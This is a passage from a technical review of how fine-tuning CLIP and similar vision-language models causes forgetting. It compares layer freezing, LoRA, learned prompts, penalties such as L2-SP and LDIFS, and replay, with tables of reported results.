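Freezing the early layers of an image encoder preserves their output for any given image, but the later layers still process that output for every image. Training the later layers can therefore change the model's answers on any task. How much the answers change depends on which layers are trained and how fast.

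The best evidence for freezing comes from Xia. Training only the last block of CLIP's image encoder on EuroSAT at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ kept 97.1% of zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 41.2% for full fine-tuning. Its accuracy on EuroSAT was 88.6%, about 3.5 points above a linear probe, while full fine-tuning was 12 points above. Where the weights changed mattered more than how much they changed in total. Last-block training at $10^{-4}$ moved the encoder's weights further than full fine-tuning at $3\cdot10^{-5}$, but it kept 83.8% of zero-shot accuracy, compared with 22.3%.

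Xia's measurements don't fully explain why. Under full fine-tuning at the highest learning rate, the entropy of attention stayed within 1.8% of its original value in the first four blocks, while in the last block it fell by 18.5% on pet breeds. Judged by entropy alone, freezing the early blocks should make little difference, but their features did change. CKA calculated on the first four blocks alone ranked the runs by retention with a correlation of 0.92. Small early changes may do disproportionate harm because all the later blocks build on them, but no experiment in the study isolates that effect.

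Freezing the early layers doesn't make a high learning rate safe, even for the target task. Some of the ProLIP experiments trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 image encoder, which holds about 15 million of its 38 million weights. With one image per class, average target accuracy was 61.3% at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but 47.5% at $10^{-4}$. CLIP gets 58.9% without fine-tuning.

The early layers are not always the right ones to freeze. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the best layers to train depend on how the new data differ from the old. For corrupted images, training only the first few layers worked best. Always freezing the early layers can therefore reduce accuracy when the new images differ mainly in low-level appearance. The paper studies accuracy on the new data, so it doesn't show that training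 only the first few layers causes less forgetting.

### Choosing weights inside each block

Another approach is to train some of the weights in every transformer block. Each block has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network (MLP). Attention multiplies its input by three matrices, the in-projections, to determine which positions to combine and what to take from them. A fourth matrix, the out-projection, writes the result back to the representation passed between blocks. The MLP works on each position separately. Its first layer detects patterns, and its second layer uses them to update the same representation.

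*Quantified Task Misalignment to Inform PEFT* (Niss, Vogt-Lowell and Tsiligkaridis, 2024) compares three ways to fine-tune CLIP ViT-B/32. Its own method, A-CLIP, trains only the attention in-projections. The other two are full fine-tuning and BitFit, which trains only the constant terms. Each run used SGD for up to 40 epochs. "Other tasks" in the table is average accuracy on CIFAR-100, DTD, MNIST, STL-10 (everyday objects) and SUN397 (scenes).

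| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on | Original | Full | A-CLIP | BitFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | target | 58.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 74.0 |
| | other tasks | 52.2 | 52.7 | 51.6 | 45.5 |
| GTSRB | target | 33.7 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 95.2 |
| | other tasks | 55.4 | 51.2 | 54.8 | 28.4 |
| SVHN | target | 27.3 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| | other tasks | 56.2 | 44.3 | 53.0 | 16.6 |

A-CLIP scored about a point lower on traffic signs and house numbers but avoided most of the loss elsewhere. It had no benefit on cars, because full fine-tuning caused no loss there. BitFit trained the fewest weights of the three methods but caused by far the most forgetting, so the number of frozen weights is a poor predictor of how much a model will forget. BitFit's learning rate was 50 times that of full fine-tuning, which probably explains much of the forgetting. Niss and colleagues did not search the settings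 rigorously, and they warn against reading much into small differences.

Full fine-tuning also did far less harm here than in Xia's experiments. After fine-tuning on traffic signs, the model still averaged 51.2% on the other tasks, whereas Xia's model fell to about 4% on CIFAR-100. The experiments differ in both their other datasets and their optimiser. SGD at a learning rate of $2\cdot10^{-5}$, used here, moves most weights much less than AdamW does, so A-CLIP's advantage might look different under AdamW.

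Niss and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which targets are risky. They treated the image vectors and text vectors of a task as clusters and computed the silhouette score. For a vector with average distance $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other one, this is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all vectors. A score near 0 means the clusters overlap, and a score near 1 means they are far apart. The forgetting across the three targets followed the same pattern as their original silhouette scores, which is a hint that tasks on which CLIP's images and texts start out badly aligned force larger changes. Three targets are too few to establish a rule.

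Zhang, Janson and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Generic Knowledge Loss with Selective Parameter Update*, compared the effects of training different parts of a block. They trained ViT-B/16 on six datasets, each divided into ten groups of classes introduced one after another, and then measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Ordinary training of both encoders lowered accuracy by 27.4 points on average. Mixing in stored images from earlier groups reduced the drop to 17.6 points. They then kept the stored images but trained only 10% of the weights in one type of layer, choosing those with the largest gradients on the new data.

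| What trained | Gain on the target datasets | Loss on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| 10% of attention layers | 20.2 | 0.3 |
| 10% of first MLP layers | 21.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% of second MLP layers | 20.5 | 1.9 |
| Random 10% of first MLP layers | 17.7 | 0.04 |

The gain is measured after training on all ten groups, so forgetting the earlier groups lowers the gain for full training. Training a randomly selected subset of the weights gained almost as much as training all of them and lost practically nothing on ImageNet. Selecting the weights carefully added a few points on the target, but the protection on ImageNet came from keeping most of the weights frozen.

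Researchers have not agreed on how to choose which weights to tune. In *Adaptive Parameter Selection for Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues rank the weight matrices and constant terms in each layer of both encoders by the average of $1/\sqrt{\hat v}$, where $\hat v$ is Adam's running estimate of the squared gradient. Their method, CLIP-AST, therefore tends to select weights with small gradients, the opposite of the choice above. With 16 images per class, it beat a strong prompt-based method by 2.2 points on average over eleven datasets. Its tests cover the target classes, other classes from the same datasets and shifted versions of ImageNet, so they provide little evidence about unrelated tasks. A bad choice can also reduce accuracy on the target itself. *Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) reports a large drop in one-shot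 accuracy when the method picks the wrong layers of the text encoder.

Some researchers who freeze most of CLIP still take other precautions. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025) trains only the twelve feed-forward layers of the image encoder, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for 1,000 steps. It also adds a loss that keeps the similarities between reference images and texts close to their values in the original CLIP.

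### Attention projections in models that write text

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough comparison of this kind in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, using LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA with a 7-billion-parameter language model. They taught it five skills: identifying birds, counting, answering medical questions, reading text in images and reading clocks. They trained each skill for one epoch on between 5,994 and 36,140 examples. They measured forgetting as the change in the model's average score on eight general benchmarks, which was 76.4 before training. The table gives this change in percentage points, first after training one skill from the original model (averaged over the five skills), then after training all five in sequence (averaged over three orders).

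| What trained | One skill: gain | One skill: other tasks | Five skills: gain | Five skills: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +33.3 | −3.2 | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Image encoder | +9.0 | −4.2 | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −2.8 | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Its MLP layers | +31.6 | −1.4 | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Its MLP layers without the final matrix | not tested | not tested | +30.5 | −2.1 |
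| Its attention projections | +24.2 | 0.0 | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Freezing either the image encoder or the language model did not prevent forgetting. Training only the language model lowered scores by 23.3 points over five skills, and training only the image encoder lowered them by 10.8. Training only the attention projections nearly eliminated the loss, but the model also learned less of the new task, gaining 56.0 points on clock reading compared with 79.8 when everything was trained.

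Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by the roles of attention and the MLP. Attention mostly selects and combines information from the input, while the last matrix of the MLP writes directly into the stream from which the model predicts its next word. Training that matrix on a narrow task can bias the model towards that task's answers. To test this, they trained on counting, then had the model caption 100 ordinary images and measured the highest probability it gave to any number word at each position. This probability rose sharply when they trained the MLP or the whole language model, but stayed near its original level when they trained the attention projections. One model captioned a picture with "There are 2 photos in the photo." Across training steps and methods, checkpoints with a stronger bias towards numbers tended to do worse on the other benchmarks (a rank correlation of −0.84).

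This also explains why freezing only the final MLP matrix helped so much, even though 3.8 billion weights were still being trained. In CLIP, too, the second MLP layers caused about twice as much loss as the first. The language model's last layers matter for the same reason. Freezing the last five of its 28 layers, rather than the early layers as is usually advised, let the model learn about as much as training all 28 and avoided most of the forgetting. Training only those last five layers taught it very little.

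The pattern held in two other models, but the size of the benefit varied. When only the attention projections were trained, Qwen2.5-VL gained 0.6 points on the other benchmarks after five skills, while LLaVA-NeXT lost 7.7 points. LLaVA-NeXT lost 35.9 points when its whole language model was trained.

For someone with a single small dataset, the one-skill columns are the relevant ones, and they show less forgetting for partial freezing to prevent. Training all of LLaVA-OneVision on the 5,994 bird photographs, the smallest of the five sets, raised bird accuracy by 37.0 points and left the other benchmarks almost unchanged (+0.1). Full training caused the largest loss with counting, whose answers all have the same narrow form. Scores on the other benchmarks fell by 9.0 points, and training only the attention projections cut that loss to 0.2.

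## Do low-rank adapters and learned prompts forget less?

Low-rank adapters usually cause much less forgetting than full fine-tuning with AdamW, but accuracy on other tasks still drops, sometimes a lot. Learned prompts don't change CLIP's weights, but a prompt trained on some classes often makes CLIP worse at recognising others. In their pure form, both methods freeze the encoders' original weights and train a small number of new parameters.

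### How LoRA works

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021, adds a small trainable term to selected frozen matrices. If $W$ is a frozen matrix with $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, the layer computes

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

$B$ is a $d_{out} \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times d_{in}$ matrix. The rank $r$ is typically between 2 and 16 in work on CLIP, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the added term. $B$ starts at zero, so before training the layer's output is the same as the original.

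An attention matrix in the image encoder of ViT-B/32 has $768 \times 768 = 589{,}824$ weights. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have $2 \times 8 \times 768 = 12{,}288$, about 2% as many. Xia put adapters of this size on two matrices in each of the twelve blocks, adding 294,912 weights. The same runs also trained all $768 \times 512 = 393{,}216$ weights of the encoder's final projection, so most of the encoder weights trained under "LoRA" were not in the low-rank adapters.

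### Why frozen weights don't freeze the model

Deleting the adapter restores the original layer, but while the adapter is active, every image passes through it, whatever the task. The added term is guaranteed to be zero only for inputs perpendicular to all $r$ rows of $A$. The rank limits how many directions the update can act in, but not how strongly it acts in each. Xia points out that someone who evaluates a LoRA checkpoint through the unmodified CLIP is measuring the pretrained model and will find no forgetting.

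Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* that confining the update to directions that matter for the target task isn't enough to prevent forgetting. They use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite a layer's output as a combination of many separate "concepts". General-purpose concepts are also active on the training images, and their directions overlap with those of the task, so a confined update can still change them. After training on aircraft, LoRA with updates confined strictly to the task's directions had 43.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 53.1% for ordinary LoRA.

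### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The most direct comparison is Xia's April 2026 study of 80 runs on ViT-B/32, with two target tasks, two methods, four learning rates ($10^{-6}$, $5\cdot10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $5\cdot10^{-5}$) and five random seeds. Before fine-tuning, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 60.22%. Each row of the table averages 20 runs.

| Target task | Method | Validation accuracy on target | CIFAR-100 afterwards |
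|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 98.96% | 11.28% |
| EuroSAT | LoRA, rank 8 | 96.59% | 45.13% |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.94% | 8.54% |
| Pets | LoRA, rank 8 | 70.76% | 58.01% |

The averages for Pets overstate LoRA's retention because they include the runs at the lowest learning rate, which barely learned the breeds (19.13%). When each method is compared at its best learning rate for Pets, LoRA at $5\cdot10^{-5}$ got 91.91% on Pets and 51.91% on CIFAR-100, while full fine-tuning at $10^{-5}$ got 91.20% and 5.01%. LoRA still forgot much less, with no loss of accuracy on Pets.

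Using the same learning rate for both methods doesn't make them move the weights equally far. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix and $s = \alpha/r$, which was 2 in these runs. The gradients for the two small matrices are

$$\nabla_B L = s\,GA^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = s\,B^\top G$$

Since $B$ starts at zero, only $B$ moves at the first step, and Adam changes each of its entries by about $\eta$. Each entry of the update $sBA$ is then a sum of eight products. If a typical entry of $A$ is between 0.02 and 0.05, as in common recipes, the sum is roughly $0.1\eta$ to $0.3\eta$, while full fine-tuning would move the same weight by about $\eta$. Part of LoRA's advantage at the same learning rate is therefore that it starts more slowly.

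The length of the runs is uncertain because Xia gives the batch size (64) and the number of epochs (20 for EuroSAT, 30 for Pets) but not the number of training images. The EuroSAT runs would have taken 500 steps with 1,600 images, as in the later study, or more than 6,000 with the 19,600 that Mukhoti and colleagues used. The high validation accuracy suggests the larger number, which would make these results weaker evidence about small datasets than they seem. A second test of forgetting, on a set of flowers, is no help because its labels seem to have been mismatched. The original CLIP scored 0.20% on it, well below random guessing among 102 classes.

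In Xia's later study, which used small datasets and only six epochs, LoRA kept between 67% and 98% of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the selected settings, against 7% to 41% for full fine-tuning. LoRA was much less accurate on the target task only for traffic signs, where it reached 80.8% and full fine-tuning reached 94.6%. The selected learning rate for LoRA was the highest one tried ($10^{-4}$) on all four targets, so a higher rate might have narrowed that gap, but LoRA would probably have forgotten more.

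The choice of rank may not matter much. In single runs on EuroSAT, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 40.51%, 47.28% and 39.35% with ranks 4, 8 and 16, showing no clear trend, compared with 9.43% for full fine-tuning.

All of these comparisons used AdamW. Niss and colleagues found that full fine-tuning forgot far less with SGD, and Mrabah and colleagues found that full fine-tuning with SGD beat adapters on target accuracy. LoRA's lead over a careful SGD run could therefore be much smaller.

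### Where LoRA still loses accuracy

In *Complementary Subspace Low-Rank Adaptation of Vision-Language Models for Few-Shot Classification*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP-LoRA, an existing method that puts rank-2 adapters in the attention layers of both encoders. They trained ViT-B/16 on a few images per class from one dataset (16, judging by the target accuracies), then measured zero-shot accuracy on ten others. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of their eleven targets.

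| Fine-tuned on | Target task, before → after | Ten other tasks, before → after | EuroSAT alone (47.5 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 → 73.4 | 65.0 → 65.3 | 45.7 |
| EuroSAT | 47.5 → 91.7 | 66.9 → 66.8 | (target) |
| Food-101 | 86.1 → 85.0 | 63.1 → 60.6 | 37.6 |
| Aircraft models | 24.7 → 54.3 | 69.2 → 65.5 | 34.8 |
| Flowers | 71.4 → 97.4 | 64.5 → 60.9 | 33.5 |
| Human actions | 66.7 → 85.3 | 65.0 → 59.2 | 27.2 |
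| Pets | 89.1 → 91.8 | 62.8 → 56.9 | 13.1 |

Averaged over all eleven targets, the loss on other tasks was 3.3 points, which is small compared with most of the results for full fine-tuning. But after training on Pets, a dataset of cats and dogs, CLIP's accuracy on satellite images fell from 47.5% to 13.1%, close to random guessing among ten classes. That drop accounts for more than half of the total loss on other tasks from training on Pets, while accuracy on Pets itself rose by 2.7 points. Training on satellite images, however, barely lowered accuracy on the other tasks, including Pets (89.1% to 87.8%).

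Wang and colleagues suspected that LoRA interferes with the most important directions of the pretrained matrices, meaning those the matrices amplify most. Their variant, Comp-LoRA, uses singular value decomposition to find these directions and keeps the update out of the top 16 of 512. It recovered about 1.1 of the 3.3 points, but accuracy on EuroSAT after training on Pets was still only 20.4%.

Kowsar and colleagues got a similar result for this kind of precaution in a different setting. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ten tasks, eight of them from VTAB-1k, a benchmark that allows 1,000 training images per task. The original CLIP averaged 82.6% zero-shot accuracy on four datasets of everyday objects and scenes. Accuracy fell to 74.1% after ordinary rank-8 LoRA and to 74.4% after OPLoRA, a variant that avoids the top singular directions. It fell only to 79.6% after LoRA-Null, which starts the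 adapter in directions that a sample of ordinary inputs doesn't activate. That fits the condition described earlier, that an update does no harm if it leaves the layer's outputs on the old inputs unchanged.

Fine-tuning on Pets was again not worthwhile. LoRA lowered accuracy on the breeds themselves from 89.8% to 82.6%, and accuracy on the four other datasets to 73.8%. CLIP already classified the breeds well, and 1,000 images were apparently enough to disrupt that ability but not to improve it.

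A model fine-tuned with LoRA can also forget what it learned in an earlier round of LoRA. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers in text, on questions about eye images and then on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology slides. After 15 epochs on the slides, the model with ordinary LoRA had lost over 50% of its accuracy on the eye images. A version with several adapters and a router that chooses among them for each input lost over 20%. The paper's own method, in which each adapter starts from a different part of the pretrained matrix, lost 5%.

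This loss differs from the others in this section because the lost knowledge of eye images was at least partly in $A$ and $B$, which the second round of training could overwrite. Freezing $W$ protects only what $W$ already contained. Someone with two small datasets can avoid the problem by training a separate adapter for each, if it is clear which adapter to use for each image.

### Learned prompts

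Prompt learning leaves even the layers alone. CoOp, which Kaiyang Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the words "a photo of a" with $T$ trainable vectors $v_1, \dots, v_T$. If $g$ is the frozen text encoder, the text vector for class $c$ becomes

$$t_c = g(v_1, \dots, v_T, \text{name}_c)$$

Training adjusts the prompt vectors by passing the gradient back through the text encoder, whose weights stay fixed. With 16 vectors of 512 numbers, there are 8,192 trainable weights. Replacing the learned vectors with the old text template restores the original CLIP.

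The trouble starts when the learned vectors are used with new class names. Training only compares the trained classes with one another, so the vectors can settle on values that separate those classes well and place other names badly. The standard test is the one with split classes described earlier, here with 16 training images per class and eleven datasets. Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2026), in *MMLoP*, compiled the results for ViT-B/16, in per cent:

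| Method | Year | Trained classes | Untrained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 2021 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| CoOp | 2022 | 82.7 | 63.2 |
| CoCoOp | 2022 | 80.5 | 71.7 |
| MaPLe | 2023 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| PromptSRC | 2023 | 84.2 | 75.5 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 2024 | 85.3 | 70.6 |
| CoPrompt | 2024 | 84.0 | 77.2 |
| MMLoP | 2026 | 83.8 | 76.0 |

CoOp lost an average of 11 points of accuracy on the untrained classes, and on textures it fell from 59.9% to 41.2%. CoCoOp, by the same group, added a small network that adjusts the vectors to each image, which cut the average loss to 2.5 points. MaPLe and later methods put trainable vectors into several layers of both encoders, and many of them penalise drift from the original CLIP's features. In Ghiasvand and colleagues' method, that penalty alone raised accuracy on untrained classes from 71.4% to 74.5%.

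The best prompt methods now do better on average than the original CLIP on classes they never trained on, but the average depends heavily on one dataset, EuroSAT. MMLoP's average advantage over CLIP is 1.8 points with EuroSAT and 0.4 without it, because its accuracy on EuroSAT's untrained land types is 15 points higher than CLIP's. On flowers, none of the 19 methods in the comparison matched the original CLIP's 77.8% on untrained classes.

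Progress since then has come in small steps. The usual summary score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is low if either one is low. CLIP scores 71.70 and CoOp 71.66, so CoOp's gain and loss almost exactly cancel out. CoPrompt scores 80.48, and *ProCAP* (September 2026) scores 81.33. *Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* (March 2026) reported a gain of 1.55 points on untrained classes over the leading earlier methods, excluding those that use a large language model or extra unlabelled images.

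This test doesn't cover unrelated tasks. Wang and colleagues report accuracy on ten other datasets after training on ImageNet, which is an easy case because ImageNet is broad. The average was 65.0% for the original CLIP, 63.9% with CoOp, 65.7% with CoCoOp, 66.3% with MaPLe and 65.3% with CLIP-LoRA, so learned prompts have no clear advantage over LoRA here.

### Is an adapter necessary?

A linear probe can't cause forgetting, and the main objection to it has been its poor accuracy with few images. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, argue that this is mostly a matter of using the class names properly. In their model, a class name is worth $\kappa$ labelled images, and the best estimate of a class's centre is

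$$\hat m_c = \frac{n\,\bar x_c + \kappa\,t_c}{n+\kappa}$$

where $\bar x_c$ is the average of the $n$ image vectors. They found that $\kappa$ is about 4 for CLIP, so the name has 80% of the weight with one image and 20% with sixteen. Their probe, TASP, applies the same idea to logistic regression on frozen features.

With ViT-B/16 and sixteen images per class, average accuracy over the eleven datasets is 81.4% for the TASP probe, 80.0% for CoOp and 83.0% for CLIP-LoRA. With one image per class, the averages are 71.1%, 67.6% and 72.5%. CLIP-LoRA's lead over TASP is largest with two images per class, at 75.5% against 73.6%, so it gains at most about two points on average over a method that forgets nothing.

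Changing the encoder makes a bigger difference. PE-Core-L, a larger and newer model of the same type as CLIP, gets 83.8% on these datasets without fine-tuning, slightly more than CLIP-LoRA reaches with sixteen images per class. Adding TASP raises this to 91.4%.

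## Does it help to penalise change or to replay old data?

Penalising change and replaying data can each prevent much of the forgetting in CLIP. The best penalties keep the model's features or outputs close to the original, and on several benchmarks they removed nearly all of the measured forgetting with little reduction in performance on the target task. Replay mixes old or similar data into the new training and preserves the model's abilities on the kinds of data replayed. Most of the tests used thousands of training images, so it is less clear how well either approach works with a few dozen.

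All of these methods add a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}$$

$L_{\text{target}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods differ in what $L_{\text{keep}}$ compares and which data it uses.

### Penalties on the weights

L2-SP, which Xuhong Li and colleagues published in 2018, penalises the squared distance between the current weights and the pretrained ones:

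$$L_{\text{keep}} = \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

This penalty differs from ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so does nothing to keep the model near CLIP. In work on CLIP, the penalty usually applies to the image encoder but not the head. Setting $\lambda = 0$ then gives full fine-tuning, and an infinitely large $\lambda$ gives a linear probe.

L2-SP treats all weights as equally important. EWC (elastic weight consolidation), from James Kirkpatrick and colleagues in 2017, gives each weight its own importance $F_i$:

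$$L_{\text{keep}} = \frac12\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The average is over the old task's data. If small changes to a weight strongly affect the old predictions, $F_i$ is large and the penalty holds that weight in place, while unimportant weights can move freely. Ding and colleagues consider this penalty impractical for CLIP because the importances would have to come from its costly pretraining. Importances estimated on a public dataset instead would reflect only what matters for that dataset.

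Distance between weights is also an indirect measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Doubling all the weights in one linear layer and halving those in the next moves the weights far from their starting values without changing any answer. But small coordinated changes to the weights can alter the output a lot, as in the worst-case calculation for a 768 by 768 matrix.

### Penalties on the features

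Mukhoti and colleagues therefore proposed LDIFS, which penalises changes in the features of the target task's own training images $x_i$:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert\Phi_\theta(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

$\Phi$ joins the features from five points in the image encoder. At each point, ViT-B/32 has 50 vectors of 768 numbers, or 38,400 numbers in all, so $\Phi$ contains 192,000 numbers per image.

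The table compares the two penalties with unpenalised fine-tuning in their ten-dataset benchmark. In all three cases the head started as a trained linear probe.

| Target task | Target accuracy, no penalty | L2-SP | LDIFS | ΔLP on other tasks, no penalty | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 72.18 | 74.63 | 75.27 | −1.76 | +0.01 | +0.53 |
| Stanford Cars | 84.95 | 83.87 | 85.26 | −0.63 | +0.47 | −0.18 |
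| RESISC45 | 95.56 | 94.13 | 95.13 | −2.27 | +0.66 | +0.90 |
| EuroSAT | 98.87 | 98.20 | 98.22 | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| GTSRB | 98.53 | 95.00 | 97.81 | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.71 | 97.66 | 97.24 | −0.81 | +1.16 | +1.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.41 | 86.94 | 88.99 | −0.11 | +1.03 | +0.86 |
| MNIST | 99.68 | 99.18 | 99.52 | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| SVHN | 97.50 | 96.54 | 96.95 | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
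| ImageNet | 82.12 | 80.78 | 82.21 | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

L2-SP removed most of the accuracy loss, and LDIFS produced a small gain for eight of the ten targets. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT with LDIFS, probe accuracy rose on all eight other datasets, by 0.13 to 3.03 points.

L2-SP lowered target accuracy more than LDIFS did. It reached 95.0% on GTSRB, compared with 98.53% without a penalty, and its average over the ten targets was 0.9 points lower. LDIFS barely lowered the average. On DTD, the smallest dataset, both penalties improved target accuracy, perhaps because they reduced overfitting.

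The zero-shot results are similar to the linear-probe results. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, average zero-shot accuracy on the other eight datasets fell by 10.8 points without a penalty and by 0.8 points with L2-SP, but rose by 2.1 points with LDIFS.

A penalty does not remove the mismatch with the text vectors that comes from starting with a trained probe. On DTD, fine-tuning with LDIFS raised zero-shot accuracy on the textures by 0.7 points when the head started as a probe and by 33.1 when it started as the text vectors. With the text-vector start, zero-shot accuracy on the other datasets fell by 1.0 point on average, compared with 11.4 without a penalty. Starting from the text vectors is therefore the better choice for anyone who classifies with typed descriptions.

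A penalty computed only on the fine-tuning images can also protect a model's features for other kinds of images. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images with LDIFS, the features of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign images stayed close to their original values. This is consistent with the linear model of Kumar and colleagues, in which a penalty on the training images restrains exactly the directions in which fine-tuning changes the features.

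### Why matching only the last layer works less well

Mukhoti and colleagues also applied LDIFS to the last layer alone. On EuroSAT this preserved much less accuracy on other datasets, and features across the whole network moved further.

A penalty on changes to the last layer's output can be zero on the training images even when the encoder's output for other images has changed. Suppose a two-layer encoder computes $h = ax_1 + x_2$ and outputs $z = bh$, with $a = b = 1$ at the start, and the only training image is $(1,0)$. If training changes the weights to $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, the output for $(1,0)$ is still 1, so the penalty is zero, but the output for $(0,1)$ has fallen from 1 to 0.5. A penalty that includes $h$ would be positive, because $h$ for the training image has risen from 1 to 2.

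Using more varied images is another solution, since a last-layer penalty would catch the change if it were also applied to $(0,1)$. Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned the image encoder of SigLIP, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, on photographs of online products. They measured forgetting by testing how well the encoder could find similar photographs of food. Their feature penalty used only the last layer, but they applied it to ImageNet images, which were unrelated to the target task.

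A strong enough feature penalty kept food search almost at its original level, though each increase in strength made product search worse. L2-SP alone did not preserve food search at any strength that still let the model learn, although it did well in the benchmark above. Ypsilantis and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the type of task, since they tested search among classes the model had never trained on. They eventually combined both penalties. In their experiments, outside images that resembled the target task did harm, and unrelated ones worked better.

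### Matching the old model's answers

Learning without forgetting (LwF), by Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem, keeps the model's predictions the same and lets its features change. It runs each new training image through both the old and the new model and compares their class probabilities:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = -\sum_c p^{\text{old}}_c \log p^{\text{new}}_c$$

This is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. (The papers that adapt it to CLIP print $p^{\text{old}}$ and $p^{\text{new}}$ the other way round, which is presumably a slip, since that loss would reward putting all the probability on the old model's top class.)

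The sum should run over the old classes, but CLIP has no list of them. Ding and colleagues first used the target classes instead, then proposed VR-LwF ("learning without forgetting via replayed vocabulary"), which uses random "sentences" as classes. Each batch includes 100 of these, each made of ten words drawn at random from CLIP's vocabulary, and the loss penalises changes in each image's probabilities over them. CLIP depends surprisingly little on grammar. When they shuffled the words of real captions, CLIP still ranked the right caption first for 54.06% of images, down from 69.34% but far above chance.

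The table gives their results for training both encoders on COCO objects, in per cent.

| | COCO objects | Zero-shot, ImageNet classes | Image-to-caption R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 25.36 | 62.62 | 69.34 |
| No penalty | 74.21 | 44.17 | 32.54 |
| LwF | 74.41 | 58.75 | 62.34 |
| VR-LwF | 72.82 | 62.03 | 68.34 |

VR-LwF recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy but lowered target-task accuracy by 1.4 points. It needs no outside images or captions. When the model was trained on eight groups of classes in turn, VR-LwF reduced the average accuracy drop on earlier groups from 18.45 points to 1.36, and zero-shot accuracy ended at 63.91%, slightly above the original model's.

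Most of VR-LwF's advantage over LwF depends on training the text encoder. When only the image encoder was trained, zero-shot accuracy was 58.58% with VR-LwF and 57.19% with LwF. VR-LwF's random sentences add variety to the texts, but the images still come only from the target task.

### Replaying earlier tasks and outside images

Classic replay stores examples from earlier tasks and keeps training on them. In the eleven-dataset sequence of Zheng and colleagues, the replay method iCaRL ended with 80.1% average accuracy on the datasets it had trained on, compared with 77.3% for plain fine-tuning. But its Transfer score (zero-shot accuracy on datasets it had not yet trained on) was only 50.4%, compared with 44.6% for plain fine-tuning and 69.4% for the original CLIP.

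Mukhoti and colleagues tested the extreme case of replay, training CLIP again on all the data from earlier tasks each time a new one arrived. After training on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and aerial scenes in turn, the model had lost only 0.02 points on house numbers. But its average probe accuracy on six other datasets had fallen by 4.7 points, almost as much as with plain fine-tuning (5.1). Replaying earlier target tasks therefore protects those tasks but does little to preserve the rest of what CLIP knew.

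CLIP's pretraining data are private, so Zheng and colleagues used a public reference set instead. Their method, ZSCL, takes 100,000 ImageNet images and a separate collection of captions, which need not match the images. It keeps the model's probabilities over captions for each image, and over images for each caption, close to those of the original CLIP. It also adds the L2-SP weight penalty and averages the weights during training.

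The full method reached a Transfer score of 68.1%, 1.3 points below the original CLIP, and 83.6% accuracy on the datasets it had trained on. LwF reached 56.9% and 74.6%, respectively. Removing the weight penalty lowered Transfer to 62.2% but raised final accuracy on the trained datasets by 0.9 points.

Zheng and colleagues varied the reference data with the output-matching term as the only protection. The results suggest what such data need:

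- Captions matter a lot. Transfer was 51.8% when the texts were only the current task's class names, 56.8% with ImageNet's class names and 58.9% with 13,000 captions. A thousand random sentences did almost as well (58.7%).
- Variety of images matters more than their number. Cutting the set from 100,000 images to 1,000 lowered Transfer by 0.5 points, but cutting it from 1,000 classes to 10 lowered it by 3.0.
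- The current task's own images gave almost the same Transfer score as ImageNet images (56.7% and 56.8%) if the texts were varied. They gave lower accuracy on the trained datasets at the end (80.2% and 83.0%).
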